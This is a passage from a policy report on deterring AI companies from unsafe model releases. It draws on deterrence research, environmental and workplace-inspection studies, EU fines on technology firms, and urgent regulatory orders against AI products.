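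Nagin interprets these results as diminishing returns. Going from no punishment to a short one has a large effect, while adding years to an already long sentence has little or none. In support he cites a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, who used the phrase "the miracle of the cells" for their finding that the imminent threat of a short jail term was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue fines.

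Research on people who have already been punished has found similar results. Denmark has lengthened sentences several times, often by less than a month, and the Danish Ministry of Justice's *The impact of increasing the severity of sentences* (2016) found no effect on reoffending, though it questions whether such small increases should be expected to have one. The ministry's later review, *The effects of punishment in relation to offenders the population and victims* (2020), reports that studies of sentence length typically find no effect on reoffending either, except for traffic offences.

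Nagin and his co-authors concluded that prison has no effect on later offending, or makes it slightly worse. But Jordan and co-authors (2023) found that in borderline cases, where one judge would send a defendant to prison and another would not, prison led to large and lasting reductions in reoffending among first offenders. Repeat offenders committed fewer crimes only while they were locked up. Averages that combine both groups can therefore hide an effect on people facing their first punishment.

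Certainty does not always deter much more than severity. In the English and Welsh data, burglary fell about as much with a 1% longer sentence as with a 1% higher detection rate. The elasticity in the Italian pardon study is about twice the one for policing in London, but the two are not comparable, because 10% more police officers do not make arrest 10% more likely. Studies consistently find that adding to already heavy punishments achieves little.

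### How far this applies to companies

Offences committed for gain respond more to enforcement than violence does, and launching an AI system early without an evaluation is an offence of this kind. Theft and burglary fell with higher detection in England and Wales, and property and organised crime fell after the Italian court mergers, but violence did not change in either study. Organised crime is the closest example in these studies to an organisation with planning and advisers. In Italy it declined soon after the reform, while property crime took about four years to show a clear difference. Denti and Di Cataldo suggest that criminal groups anticipate changes in how courts will work. A company with a legal department should be at least as attentive to such changes.

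Nagin's conclusion about apprehension is harder to apply to AI companies. In the English and Welsh data, police detected only 17% of burglaries, so a burglar's main hope is to remain unidentified, whereas everybody knows which company released a model. The regulator still has to discover that the company skipped an evaluation. This is comparable to apprehension, so the police studies offer some support for spending money on inspections, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. But a company with good lawyers may expect to avoid punishment after the violation is discovered, and there is much less evidence about those later stages.

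The findings on severity apply least well to AI developers, partly because impatience weakens the deterrent effect of a longer prison sentence much more than that of a larger fine. The diminishing returns Nagin describes also concern penalties that offenders already know and expect. No AI developer has yet paid a fine under the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so the first substantial fine would be closer to the change from no punishment to some punishment, which had the largest effects on individuals.

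The Czech result could apply to a company that doubts whether anyone will enforce the rules, because even a late fine would show that someone does. It is less clear that the lesson would last if whoever approved the launch has been replaced by the time the fine arrives. The Czech data include a similar problem on a small scale, since the town sends tickets for company cars to the firm instead of the employee who was driving. Delay reduced on-time payment slightly less for company cars than for private ones. But that finding concerns how a firm's accounts department handles a $40 bill, and a decision to launch a model early involves different people and far more money.

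## Studies of inspections and penalties on regulated companies

Launching an AI model early is more like the decisions that pollution and workplace-safety agencies regulate than like a driver's decision to risk a $40 speeding ticket. A paper mill that skips maintenance, or a factory that leaves a saw unguarded, saves money now and risks a penalty later. Economists have used the agencies' records to measure how such companies respond to inspections and penalties. The evidence is strongest on certainty and publicity, more limited on severity, and very limited on speed.

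### Fines on paper mills

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting the organic waste and suspended solids it could discharge into rivers, and had to report its discharges every month. The mills had 423 violations over the nine years. State agencies and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded with 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and 44 formal orders or notices that carried no fine.

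The researchers estimated how each kind of action changed later violations, allowing for differences between states, years and mills.

| Action | Effect in the first year | Effect in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A fine on any mill in the state | 64% fewer violations statewide | 27% fewer (could be chance) |
| A 1% larger fine | 0.11% fewer violations statewide | 0.04% fewer (could be chance) |
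| A formal order or notice without a fine | None detected | None detected |
| An inspection | Fewer violations at that mill | None detected |

Almost all of the effect of a fine was general deterrence. Including an extra effect on the fined mill raised the estimate only from 64% to 67%, and that extra effect could easily have been chance. Earlier researchers looked only at the punished plant, so they missed most of the benefit.

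The fines alone cannot explain so large a response. Regulators issued 24 fines for 423 violations, so a mill that exceeded its limit could expect to pay less than $3,000 on average. Shimshack and Ward think that mills did not know how tough their regulator was and learned from what happened to their neighbours. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined any mill for these discharges during the period, so in most places mills would have learned something new from a fine. The drivers in Říčany, who slowed down once a ticket showed them that the speed limit was enforced, may have reacted for a similar reason. The mills also faced consequences beyond the fine, such as bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator.

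The study is therefore mainly evidence about certainty, specifically how certain a sanction seems to companies that have not had one. It gives less support to severity as a deterrent. If the estimate held for large changes, doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. But the fines ranged from $500 to $600,000, so the study offers little guidance on fines of hundreds of millions of dollars.

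Regulators tend to issue fines after a bad spell, so violations might have fallen afterwards even without the fine. The delay before fines makes that explanation less likely here, because unusually bad spells at a mill lasted no more than about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

The mills reported their own discharges, so they might have responded to fines by hiding violations instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward found that mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine. This is only a partial check, because inspectors had to discuss each visit with the managers beforehand, and a mill could have reduced its discharges for the visit. The stronger safeguard against false reports was probably that an employee who falsified one risked jail, whereas the company paid the fine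 for a discharge.

The null result for formal orders is only weak evidence against favouring quick orders over slow fines, because these orders mostly told a mill to comply with a limit it already had to meet. The mill went on making paper, so the orders cost it far less than a withdrawal order would cost an AI developer. The result is more relevant to warnings, requests for information and findings of non-compliance that cost the company nothing. An AI regulator can issue these quickly, but they may do little unless companies expect a fine to follow.

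Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and found that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*, they also noted that companies an agency has already targeted are substantially less likely to violate again. In a later study, Shimshack and Ward found that more enforcement led even compliant plants to cut their emissions further below the limit. If AI companies responded similarly, the most careful developers might add safeguards after seeing a regulator punish a careless one.

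### Penalties that rise with repeated violations

An agency can also base the size of a penalty on a company's record. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA designates the worst and most persistent offenders as "high priority violators", who face more inspections and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system.

One example is a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, pressure built up, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a smaller release in 2012, the regulator fined it twice as much as it had for a similar release before the leak. The heavier penalties continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

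To measure the effect of escalation across the country, Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment or risk further penalties. They fitted it to seven years of records, with over 2.3 million quarterly observations of plants. An earlier version of their paper estimates that being a high priority violator was as costly to the average plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, apart from any actual fines, while a new investment was as costly as a fine of $480,000. Being a high priority violator would alone take 11 years to cost a plant as much as the investment, so the higher fines that came with the status must have provided much of the incentive to invest.

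The researchers then simulated a system in which all violators faced the same fines. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Keeping damage at its existing level would require 519% more in fines.

Escalating fines can achieve much more than flat fines with the same money. Suppose ten plants have each broken a limit once, and each expects three more violations unless it makes a $300,000 repair. If every violation brings a $50,000 fine, each plant will pay $150,000 in fines rather than make the repair. If the first violation brings no fine but the next brings one of $400,000, all ten make the repair and nobody is fined. The regulator does not need to know in advance which plants will be difficult, because the larger fine applies only to those that offend again.

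Escalation raises the certainty of sanctions as well as their severity, because high priority violators face more inspections. Blundell and colleagues estimate that escalating faster than the EPA already does would have little further effect. Their estimates come from simulations that assume plants understand the system and regulators would apply the alternative rules as written. In the regime they study, a first violation is usually tolerable, but leaving a first offence unpunished would be a poor rule for releasing a model that could help people make weapons.

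The EPA's written policy is that a fine should reflect both the gravity of a violation and the plant's economic gain from it. But Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* found Clean Air Act violations that remained profitable after the company had paid its penalty. In every such case the EPA had the legal authority to impose a larger penalty, and its own policies called for one. The most profitable violations were also the most harmful in terms of emissions. A high legal maximum does not make penalties severe if the regulator settles for much less, and companies that follow past cases will notice what regulators actually collect.

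### More inspections and better-aimed inspections

The most direct way to test the effect of certainty is to inspect some companies more often than others. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment of this kind with an environmental regulator in India. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

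The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's ordinary inspections did. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and might go to the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of these choices. In its simulations, the regulator's own inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator still had poor information about plants' pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

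Certainty may still matter despite this result, because the experiment raised only the first probability in Nagin's chain, and did so for plants that mostly had little to hide. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by opening the same routine file on every provider, while a tip from an employee might lead it to the one serious violation.

Inspections did somewhat better in American workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in high-injury industries in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Employment, sales, credit ratings and business survival did not change, which suggests that employers could afford the improvements.

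The agency chose the workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it had drawn them from, so they had to find the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor rates the study's evidence as moderate for this reason, but notes that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

A larger study followed 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces overseen by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which chose at random which of them to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the researchers' pre-planned analysis. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About 80% of them were actually inspected, and the estimated reduction for those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries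 per workplace. Inspections cost OSHA an average of $3,400 each, or about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that an inspection in the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because, within three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. Dividing the 3% difference by the 56-point difference in inspection rates roughly corrects for this and gives about 5%. The longer follow-up and the method probably account for the rest, so 4% to 9% is a reasonable range for the effect.

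Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. A much simpler rule, inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries, would have prevented nearly as many. This agrees with the Indian result that the choice of target matters at least as much as the number of visits.

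It is not clear how much of the reduction in injuries was due to deterrence. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw can prevent an injury even if the employer does not fear a fine. Inspections of AI developers could have the same benefit, especially for newer companies with small safety teams, but a regulator should not count this benefit as evidence that the threat of penalties works.

### Publicity as a sanction

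In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly. Where the cutoff was $40,000, an employer with a $41,000 penalty was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper than one with a $39,000 penalty, although their violations were about equally bad. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used these cutoffs to measure how publicity affected other employers.

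This study isolates the factor it tests, publicity, better than any other study here. Employers just above and just below the cutoff faced the same chance of an inspection, owed almost the same penalty and waited about as long for it. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of each employer.

Workplaces near an employer just above OSHA's cutoff for issuing a press release had about 0.45 fewer violations at each later inspection than those near an employer just below it, which averaged 2.36. This is a 19% difference. OSHA did not follow its rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing the 19% difference by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of an actual press release, a 73% fall in violations. The improvement appeared immediately and lasted for the three years that Johnson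 followed. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

Johnson tested whether the method would show effects where none should exist. There was no change at imaginary cutoffs set at other amounts. Before 2009, only two regions used the $40,000 rule, and the improvement appeared only there.

The finding on accidents is less secure. Johnson's 2017 working paper reports that groups of workplaces near an employer above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalization of several workers. If press releases caused that fall, dividing by the same 26 points would imply that each one prevented more than 100% of such accidents, which is impossible. Press releases may have reduced accidents, but chance has probably inflated the estimate.

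Johnson also examined why employers responded. Violations of kinds not described in the press releases fell at least as much as those that were, which suggests that managers were not simply using the releases to learn what OSHA was checking. Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, but these included workplaces without a union. Johnson concludes that employers feared how their workers would react, for example by demanding higher pay or safer conditions.

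This explanation differs from Shimshack and Ward's theory that mills were learning about the regulator. Both may be right, since a fine on a mill also becomes news, and the paper mill study could not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the publicity. The press releases had no effect on employers in other sectors, even nearby ones, so a sanction may influence fewer companies than regulators hope.

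### Single tools and combinations

Reviews that pool many kinds of corporate offence are less encouraging about punishment. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of several tools. Used alone, only regulatory policies had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The review recommends regular inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry.

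An earlier and broader version, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), covered 106 studies and also found small but consistent benefits from combining tools. It found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, whereas the 2016 version found no significant effect. Simpson and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality. They found that older studies reported significant effects more often, perhaps because their designs were weaker. The evaluation organisation 3ie has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

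NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* highlights the finding that punitive sanctions do not consistently deter. This seems to contradict the paper mill study, in which a fine cut violations by two-thirds, but the difference may partly come from what researchers measured. A study that compares a fined company with its neighbours will find no effect if the fine improves them all equally. Anyone who pooled many such studies would conclude that fines do not work. The reviews also cover individuals, antitrust and fraud, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of these.

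The finding that combinations of tools work is also hard to apply because, as with HOPE, a good result for a package does not show which part worked. Agencies that combine tools may also have more staff and political support, which could explain their results. The finding is a fair reason not to rely on fines alone, but it is too general to show which tools an AI regulator should combine or in what order.

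### The missing evidence on speed

None of these studies compares companies penalized quickly with similar companies that received the same penalty late. Fines on paper mills took more than five months on average, while OSHA usually issues penalties a few weeks after an inspection. Both had large effects on neighbours, but the agencies, industries and penalties differed too much for the comparison to show the effect of delay. Research on companies has only recently begun to separate the effects of certainty and severity. Earnhart and Friesen described their work as the first systematic comparison of the two in environmental compliance.

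The environmental cases show how much a company can gain while a regulator is slow. Atkinson's example is the copper company ASARCO, which avoided complying with the Clean Air Act from 2005 to 2015 and, under its settlement with the government, did not comply fully until 2019. Atkinson points out that the company could meanwhile invest the money it had saved or pay it to investors.

If a smelter should spend $100 million on pollution controls today but delays for ten years, and can earn 7% a year on the money, the delay is worth about $49 million to it now. A fine paid at the end of the ten years would have to be about $97 million, almost the price of the equipment, to cancel that gain. It would have to be larger still to account for any chance of escaping the fine and for the cost of running the equipment, which the smelter also avoids during the delay.

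Daily penalties are meant to reduce the gain from delay. American law has used them against polluters, and China has borrowed the idea. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge*, a study of a Chinese pilot, argues that even small changes in the design can drastically alter companies' incentives. One such detail is the penalty's start date. If the penalty runs from the violation, a company that hides a missing safety evaluation for a year owes a year of penalties. If it runs only from the day the company disobeys an order, as the European Union's periodic penalty payments do, the company can comply as soon as the order arrives and owe no daily penalties for the hidden year. The second design encourages companies to obey orders quickly but adds nothing to the deterrent against the original violation.

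### How AI developers differ from mills and factories

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces a year, so most employers can only guess at their chances of being inspected. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so even a regulator with a few dozen staff could examine all of them each year. It would still have to choose which of each company's many models and internal uses to examine, and the extra inspections in India were wasted because of a similar problem in choosing targets.

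With few companies, news of a sanction should also spread more easily, but a regulator will find it harder to check whether the sanction worked. Shimshack and Ward needed 84 months of data on 217 mills to detect their effects, and a lottery among a handful of companies can't be expected to give a clear result.

The safety of an AI model is also harder to measure than a mill's pollution. A mill's permit sets a numerical limit, the mill reports its discharges every month, and an inspector can sample the water. No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model, and a developer's evaluation results depend on which tests it ran and how hard it tried to make the model misbehave. The closest equivalent to the mills' monthly reports would be a requirement that developers file evaluation results in a standard format, with personal liability for anyone who falsifies them. But a regulator that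 judged its success by the number of reports filed might wrongly conclude that models had become safer when only the reporting had improved.

Frequent AI model releases weaken deterrents that work slowly. The Texas refinery took about two years to go from violator to normal status, and its new equipment kept reducing pollution afterwards. A developer that launches a major model every four months would release six in that time, and each needs its own evaluation. Escalating penalties would need to be based on the company's record across all its models, because a record attached to a single model would disappear when the company retired it. If the effect of an AI fine faded as fast as it seems to have among the mills, the regulator would also have to sanction someone almost every year to keep its reputation for enforcing the rules.

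Publicity should deter AI companies from unsafe releases if people with power over the companies object to them. Researchers and engineers are costly to replace, so they may have bargaining power like that which unions gave workers in Johnson's study. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Johnson mentioned that workers at Google and Starbucks already use social media to publicise bad practices, and suggested studying whether this has a similar effect. Business customers may also leave a supplier that a regulator has named. But an unsafe factory mainly injures its own workers, whereas the people an AI model harms may be neither its developer's staff nor its customers. A warning that a model is dangerously capable could also attract some users.

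After a mill is fined, a neighbouring mill can compare its own discharges with its permit, but after a fine for inadequate AI safeguards, a rival with different safeguards may not know whether they would have passed. Some companies would probably spend more on safety than the law requires, while others would tell themselves that the case did not apply to them. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing what it tested and why the safeguards failed, as OSHA's press releases did for each violation.

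## Large fines on technology companies

The fines that Shimshack and Ward found so effective on paper mills averaged $48,000. The European Union has fined technology companies billions of euros, usually years after the conduct began, so its record shows how penalties work in practice when they are heavy but slow. Nobody can observe what Google or Meta would have done without a fine, but the timing of their changes is informative. A company that changes its conduct just before a deadline, or long before it pays, was probably responding to something other than the payment.

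### Four cases

The four cases in the table arose under different EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, the Digital Services Act governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest of them treat rivals and business customers.

| | Google Shopping | Meta's data transfers | X | Google Search and Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Competition law | GDPR | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
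| Breach began | 2008 | July 2020 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Case opened | November 2010 | August 2020 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
| Decision | June 2017 | May 2023 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Final appeal | Lost, September 2024 | Pending | Pending | No ruling yet |
| Fine | €2.42bn | €1.2bn | €120m | €890m |
| Share of yearly turnover | About 3% | About 1% | Not public, under 6% | About 0.25% |
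| Main change | September 2017 | None before the law changed | Early 2026 | Tests before the decision |

In 2008 Google began to show its own price-comparison service prominently in its search results, while rival comparison sites dropped down the page. When the Commission fined Google in 2017, it also gave the company 90 days to stop or pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. Google began letting rival services bid for places in its shopping box as the 90 days ran out, but it contested the fine for another seven years.

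The deadline explains the timing of that change better than the fine does, since stopping could no longer reduce the fine. The fine also did not end disputes over how Google ranks its own services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google still favoured its own comparison-shopping services, as well as its services for flights, trains and hotels. The newer law sets a different test, so Google could have broken it while obeying the 2017 order. But if Google had learned a general lesson from the €2.42 billion fine, it would probably have been more careful.

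In the newer case, the duty applied from 7 March 2024 and the Commission opened proceedings 18 days later. A year later, Google's compliance report confirmed that it had made no further changes. The Commission then sent Google its preliminary findings of wrongdoing. By the time of the decision, Google had begun testing new ways of presenting its shopping, hotel and flight services, which the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes as substantial progress towards compliance.

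Google's fines were €460 million for search and €430 million for restrictions on app developers. The first was 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The two fines together were therefore less than one day's revenue.

In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook data from Europe to the United States, and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had ruled in July 2020 that American law did not protect such data well enough from surveillance. Before the deadline, the EU approved a new legal framework for the transfers, so Meta never had to stop. The case is weak evidence on whether heavy fines change conduct, but it shows that a slow procedure can leave time for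 the law to change before an order takes effect.

X, formerly Twitter, received the first fine under the Digital Services Act, a total of €120 million. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three breaches that had lasted at least 27 months. X sold "verified" checkmarks to anyone who paid, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements and denied researchers proper access to public data. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the archive made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for a report, even an empty one. The public copy of the decision omits X's turnover, but the Commission noted that the fines together did not exceed 6% of it, which implies a turnover of at least €2 billion.

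X's response to the finding on checkmarks was fairly superficial. In 2025, it published a notice explaining what a checkmark meant. Verdict reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the notice was meant to show the breach was over, but the Commission continued investigating. After the fine, X relabelled the paying accounts "premium" and told users that it was "business as usual", according to the Irish Examiner's *'Spoiler: it’s business as usual'*.

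Changes to the archive and to researchers' access took longer. The decision gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan and threatened daily penalties if it did not. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). By January 2027, if X meets that deadline, researchers will have the access that the law entitled them to in August 2023.

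### How long GDPR fines take, and how many companies pay

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It has imposed nine of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to the law firm CMS. *Fines*, the commission's list of every fine it has imposed, had 35 entries in April 2026, with a sharp divide between the large and small ones.

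| Size of fine | Number imposed | Number collected | Sum imposed | Sum collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1m | 23 | 20 | €3.8m | €3.1m |
| Over €1m | 12 | 1 | €4,034.5m | €17m |

The regulator had collected 82% of the money from its small fines and 0.4% of the money from its large ones. Many of the small fines were on public bodies, schools and local companies, and all of the large ones were on technology companies. The only large fine it had collected was €17 million from Meta.

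Irish law largely explains the gap. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection, so a company with a large fine and good lawyers has a strong incentive to appeal. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reports that the courts were still dealing with preliminary questions two years later.

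The decisions are also slow. The list's reference numbers appear to include the year and month in which each inquiry opened. If so, the nine large fines with such a number took a median of about 40 months, and the slowest took more than six years. In September 2026 the regulator fined Google €403 million over location data, in a case that began with complaints dating back to 2018. Google had already changed several of its practices by then, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), and it challenged the fine within two months.

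Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a company that appeals a fine must either pay it provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported that X had paid its €120 million fine by March 2026, although it was asking a court to annul the decision.

This rule can matter as much as a large increase in the fine. Assuming a 10% annual return on money, Meta's €1.2 billion fine would have been worth about €895 million in July 2020, when the breach began, if Meta had paid it three months after the decision. Meta had still not paid in April 2026, which reduced that value to at most €694 million, unless the courts add interest. The regulator would have had to fine Meta about €1.55 billion to make up for the extra delay.

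Investors may react long before a company pays a fine. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat et al., 2021) found that share prices fell by about 1% on average in the days after companies' fines became public, a loss that usually far exceeded the fine. A fine often brings news of a data breach or a restriction on the business as well, so the fall is not a reaction to the fine alone.

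The Irish record cannot show whether large fines make other companies more careful. Shimshack and Ward could compare mills in states that had imposed a fine with mills in states that had not, but every large technology company in Europe learned of Meta's fine on the same day. Ireland has also fined Meta's services nine times, but this does not show that the fines failed to deter the company, because most of the decisions concern conduct from before the earlier fines.

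### Arguments for large fines

A large fine can get the attention of senior managers in a way that a small one does not. Accounting rules require a company to record a probable fine before it pays, and *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines*, a 2026 report in The Irish Times, describes a large example. The €4 billion is more than the roughly €2.8 billion of Irish fines on Meta's services that were under appeal in April 2026, so it presumably also covers later fines or further costs. Somebody senior at Meta has to approve a provision of that size every year. However, a company that sets money aside for a fine may simply be budgeting for it, without changing its conduct.

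The Commission can also act more directly against the person who controls a company. It made Elon Musk personally liable for X's fine, together with three companies in the group, because it treated them all as a single economic unit. Most AI developers do not have a controlling owner whom a regulator could pursue in this way.

Supporters also argue that fines help legal and safety teams get funding for compliance, because the teams can point to the penalty that the company might otherwise face. This is plausible, but none of the four cases provides evidence for it. Google's compliance reports show that it had people working on the new rules but still concluded that its existing measures were enough.

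The better argument for large fines is that the threat of one makes every lesser enforcement step before it more effective. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change its practices (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company has little reason to offer such commitments unless the alternative is expensive. This is consistent with the paper mill study, in which formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

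### Arguments against them

Large fines still take years, although the Commission has become faster. The Google Shopping case took more than six and a half years from opening to decision, while the newer Google case took 28 months and the X case two years. The newer laws help because they set specific duties, and the Commission no longer has to prove from scratch that a company dominates a market and has abused its position. But even two years is longer than the useful life of most AI models.

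Companies also contest large fines for years. On 2 July 2026, the Court of Justice upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google for its conduct over Android, eight years after the original decision (*Google Android*, 2026). X's appeal has also become a diplomatic matter. The US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support it (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

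Litigation lowers the certainty of a fine only if companies win, and in these cases they have mostly lost. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending data to China, but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending the transfers. Orders are therefore not always easier to defend than fines.

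A stronger objection is that fines are small compared with the gains. Google's €890 million fine for a 28-month breach works out at about €32 million a month. If the two practices raised Alphabet's profits by more than about 0.1% of its turnover, the company gained more from the breach than it lost to the fine. Nobody outside Google knows the true gain, but it could easily have been that large.

The Commission chose to set the fines this low. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, about 40 times the fine Google received. In the X decision, the Commission wrote that the fine must be significant to deter a company of that size, and that it had to consider what X had gained. It then set fines that it called "a relatively small proportion" of turnover but said were still a sufficient deterrent. It told Eunews (2025) that it had based the sum on the nature of the infringements,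 not on total turnover. Atkinson found that the EPA also settled for penalties far below its legal maximum.

The Commission also reduced X's fine because the law was new and nobody had been fined under it before. If the AI Office follows this practice, the first fines on AI developers will be unusually small, even though other companies probably learn the most from a first fine. Later fines may rise quickly, however. Seven months after the X decision, the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million under the same law (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

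Critics conclude that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. X's "business as usual" and Google's successive cases support this view, and Fabbri suggests that large platforms worry more about having to reveal how they work than about fines. But a company can treat a fine as a cost and still obey an order. In *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, Google told Rao (2026) that its earlier efforts to comply had significantly reduced bookings through its search results. If so, changing its product costs Google money for as long as the rule applies, which may matter more to it than a single fine worth a day's revenue.

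### Effects before the fine

A sanction can influence a company well before the company has to pay. The managers responsible are more likely to still be in their jobs when a case opens than when it ends, and customers and investors react to news. A company that changes early may also avoid a fine or receive a smaller one. Andersen's Danish study found something similar among individuals, who committed fewer offences while their cases were pending.

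There is little good evidence that opening a case is enough to change a company's conduct. Google made no further changes in the first year of the Digital Markets Act proceedings. The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 that covered scam advertisements. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the risk from such advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk reports. These conclusions are provisional, and Meta has yet to answer them.

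Companies seem to respond more once the regulator tells them what it objects to. Google apparently began testing its new search layouts after the preliminary findings, and X published its notice on checkmarks after receiving preliminary findings of its own. Neither response fully satisfied the Commission, and both companies may have had other reasons for acting. Still, preliminary findings, unlike the opening of a case, give a company a list of specific problems and a reason to fix them before the regulator sets the fine.

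Preliminary findings also come sooner than fines, but they can still take more than two years. They came seven months after proceedings opened in the X case, a year after in the Google case and 31 months after in the case on Meta's scam advertisements. For an AI model that its developer will replace within a year, only findings as quick as those in the X case would come in time to matter much. The Digital Services Act has begun to apply to AI products. Peers notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. At the pace of the X case, proceedings opened over ChatGPT at the start of 2027 would lead to preliminary findings that summer and a fine at the end of 2028.

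## Urgent orders against AI products

Regulators sometimes act before they have preliminary findings. Since 2023, authorities in Europe, Asia and the Americas have made AI companies withdraw a product or suspend a policy while an investigation was still open, sometimes within a month of the event that prompted the order. The table shows the number of days from that event to the order.

| Product and place | Event | Order | Days | What followed | Later fine or appeal |
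|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | Service back after 29 days | €15m fine, annulled in 2026 |
| Cruise driverless taxis, California | Crash, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Driverless service never returned | About $2.1m in fines |
| DeepSeek app, South Korea | Launch, January 2025 | 15 February 2025 | About 30 | Downloads back after 72 days | Corrective recommendations |
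| Grok, Indonesia | Sexualised images, late December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 15 | Access back after 22 days | Investigations elsewhere |
| Grok, Malaysia | Same | 11 January 2026 | About 15 | Access back after 12 days | Investigations elsewhere |
| WhatsApp terms, Italy | New terms, 15 October 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 70 | Rivals kept access, then had to pay | EU case extended to Italy |
| WhatsApp terms, Brazil | Same | 12 January 2026 | 89 | Rivals had to pay | Daily fine of 250,000 reais |
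| WhatsApp terms, EU | Same | 9 June 2026 | 237 | Rivals have free access | Meta appealed in August 2026 |

### ChatGPT in Italy

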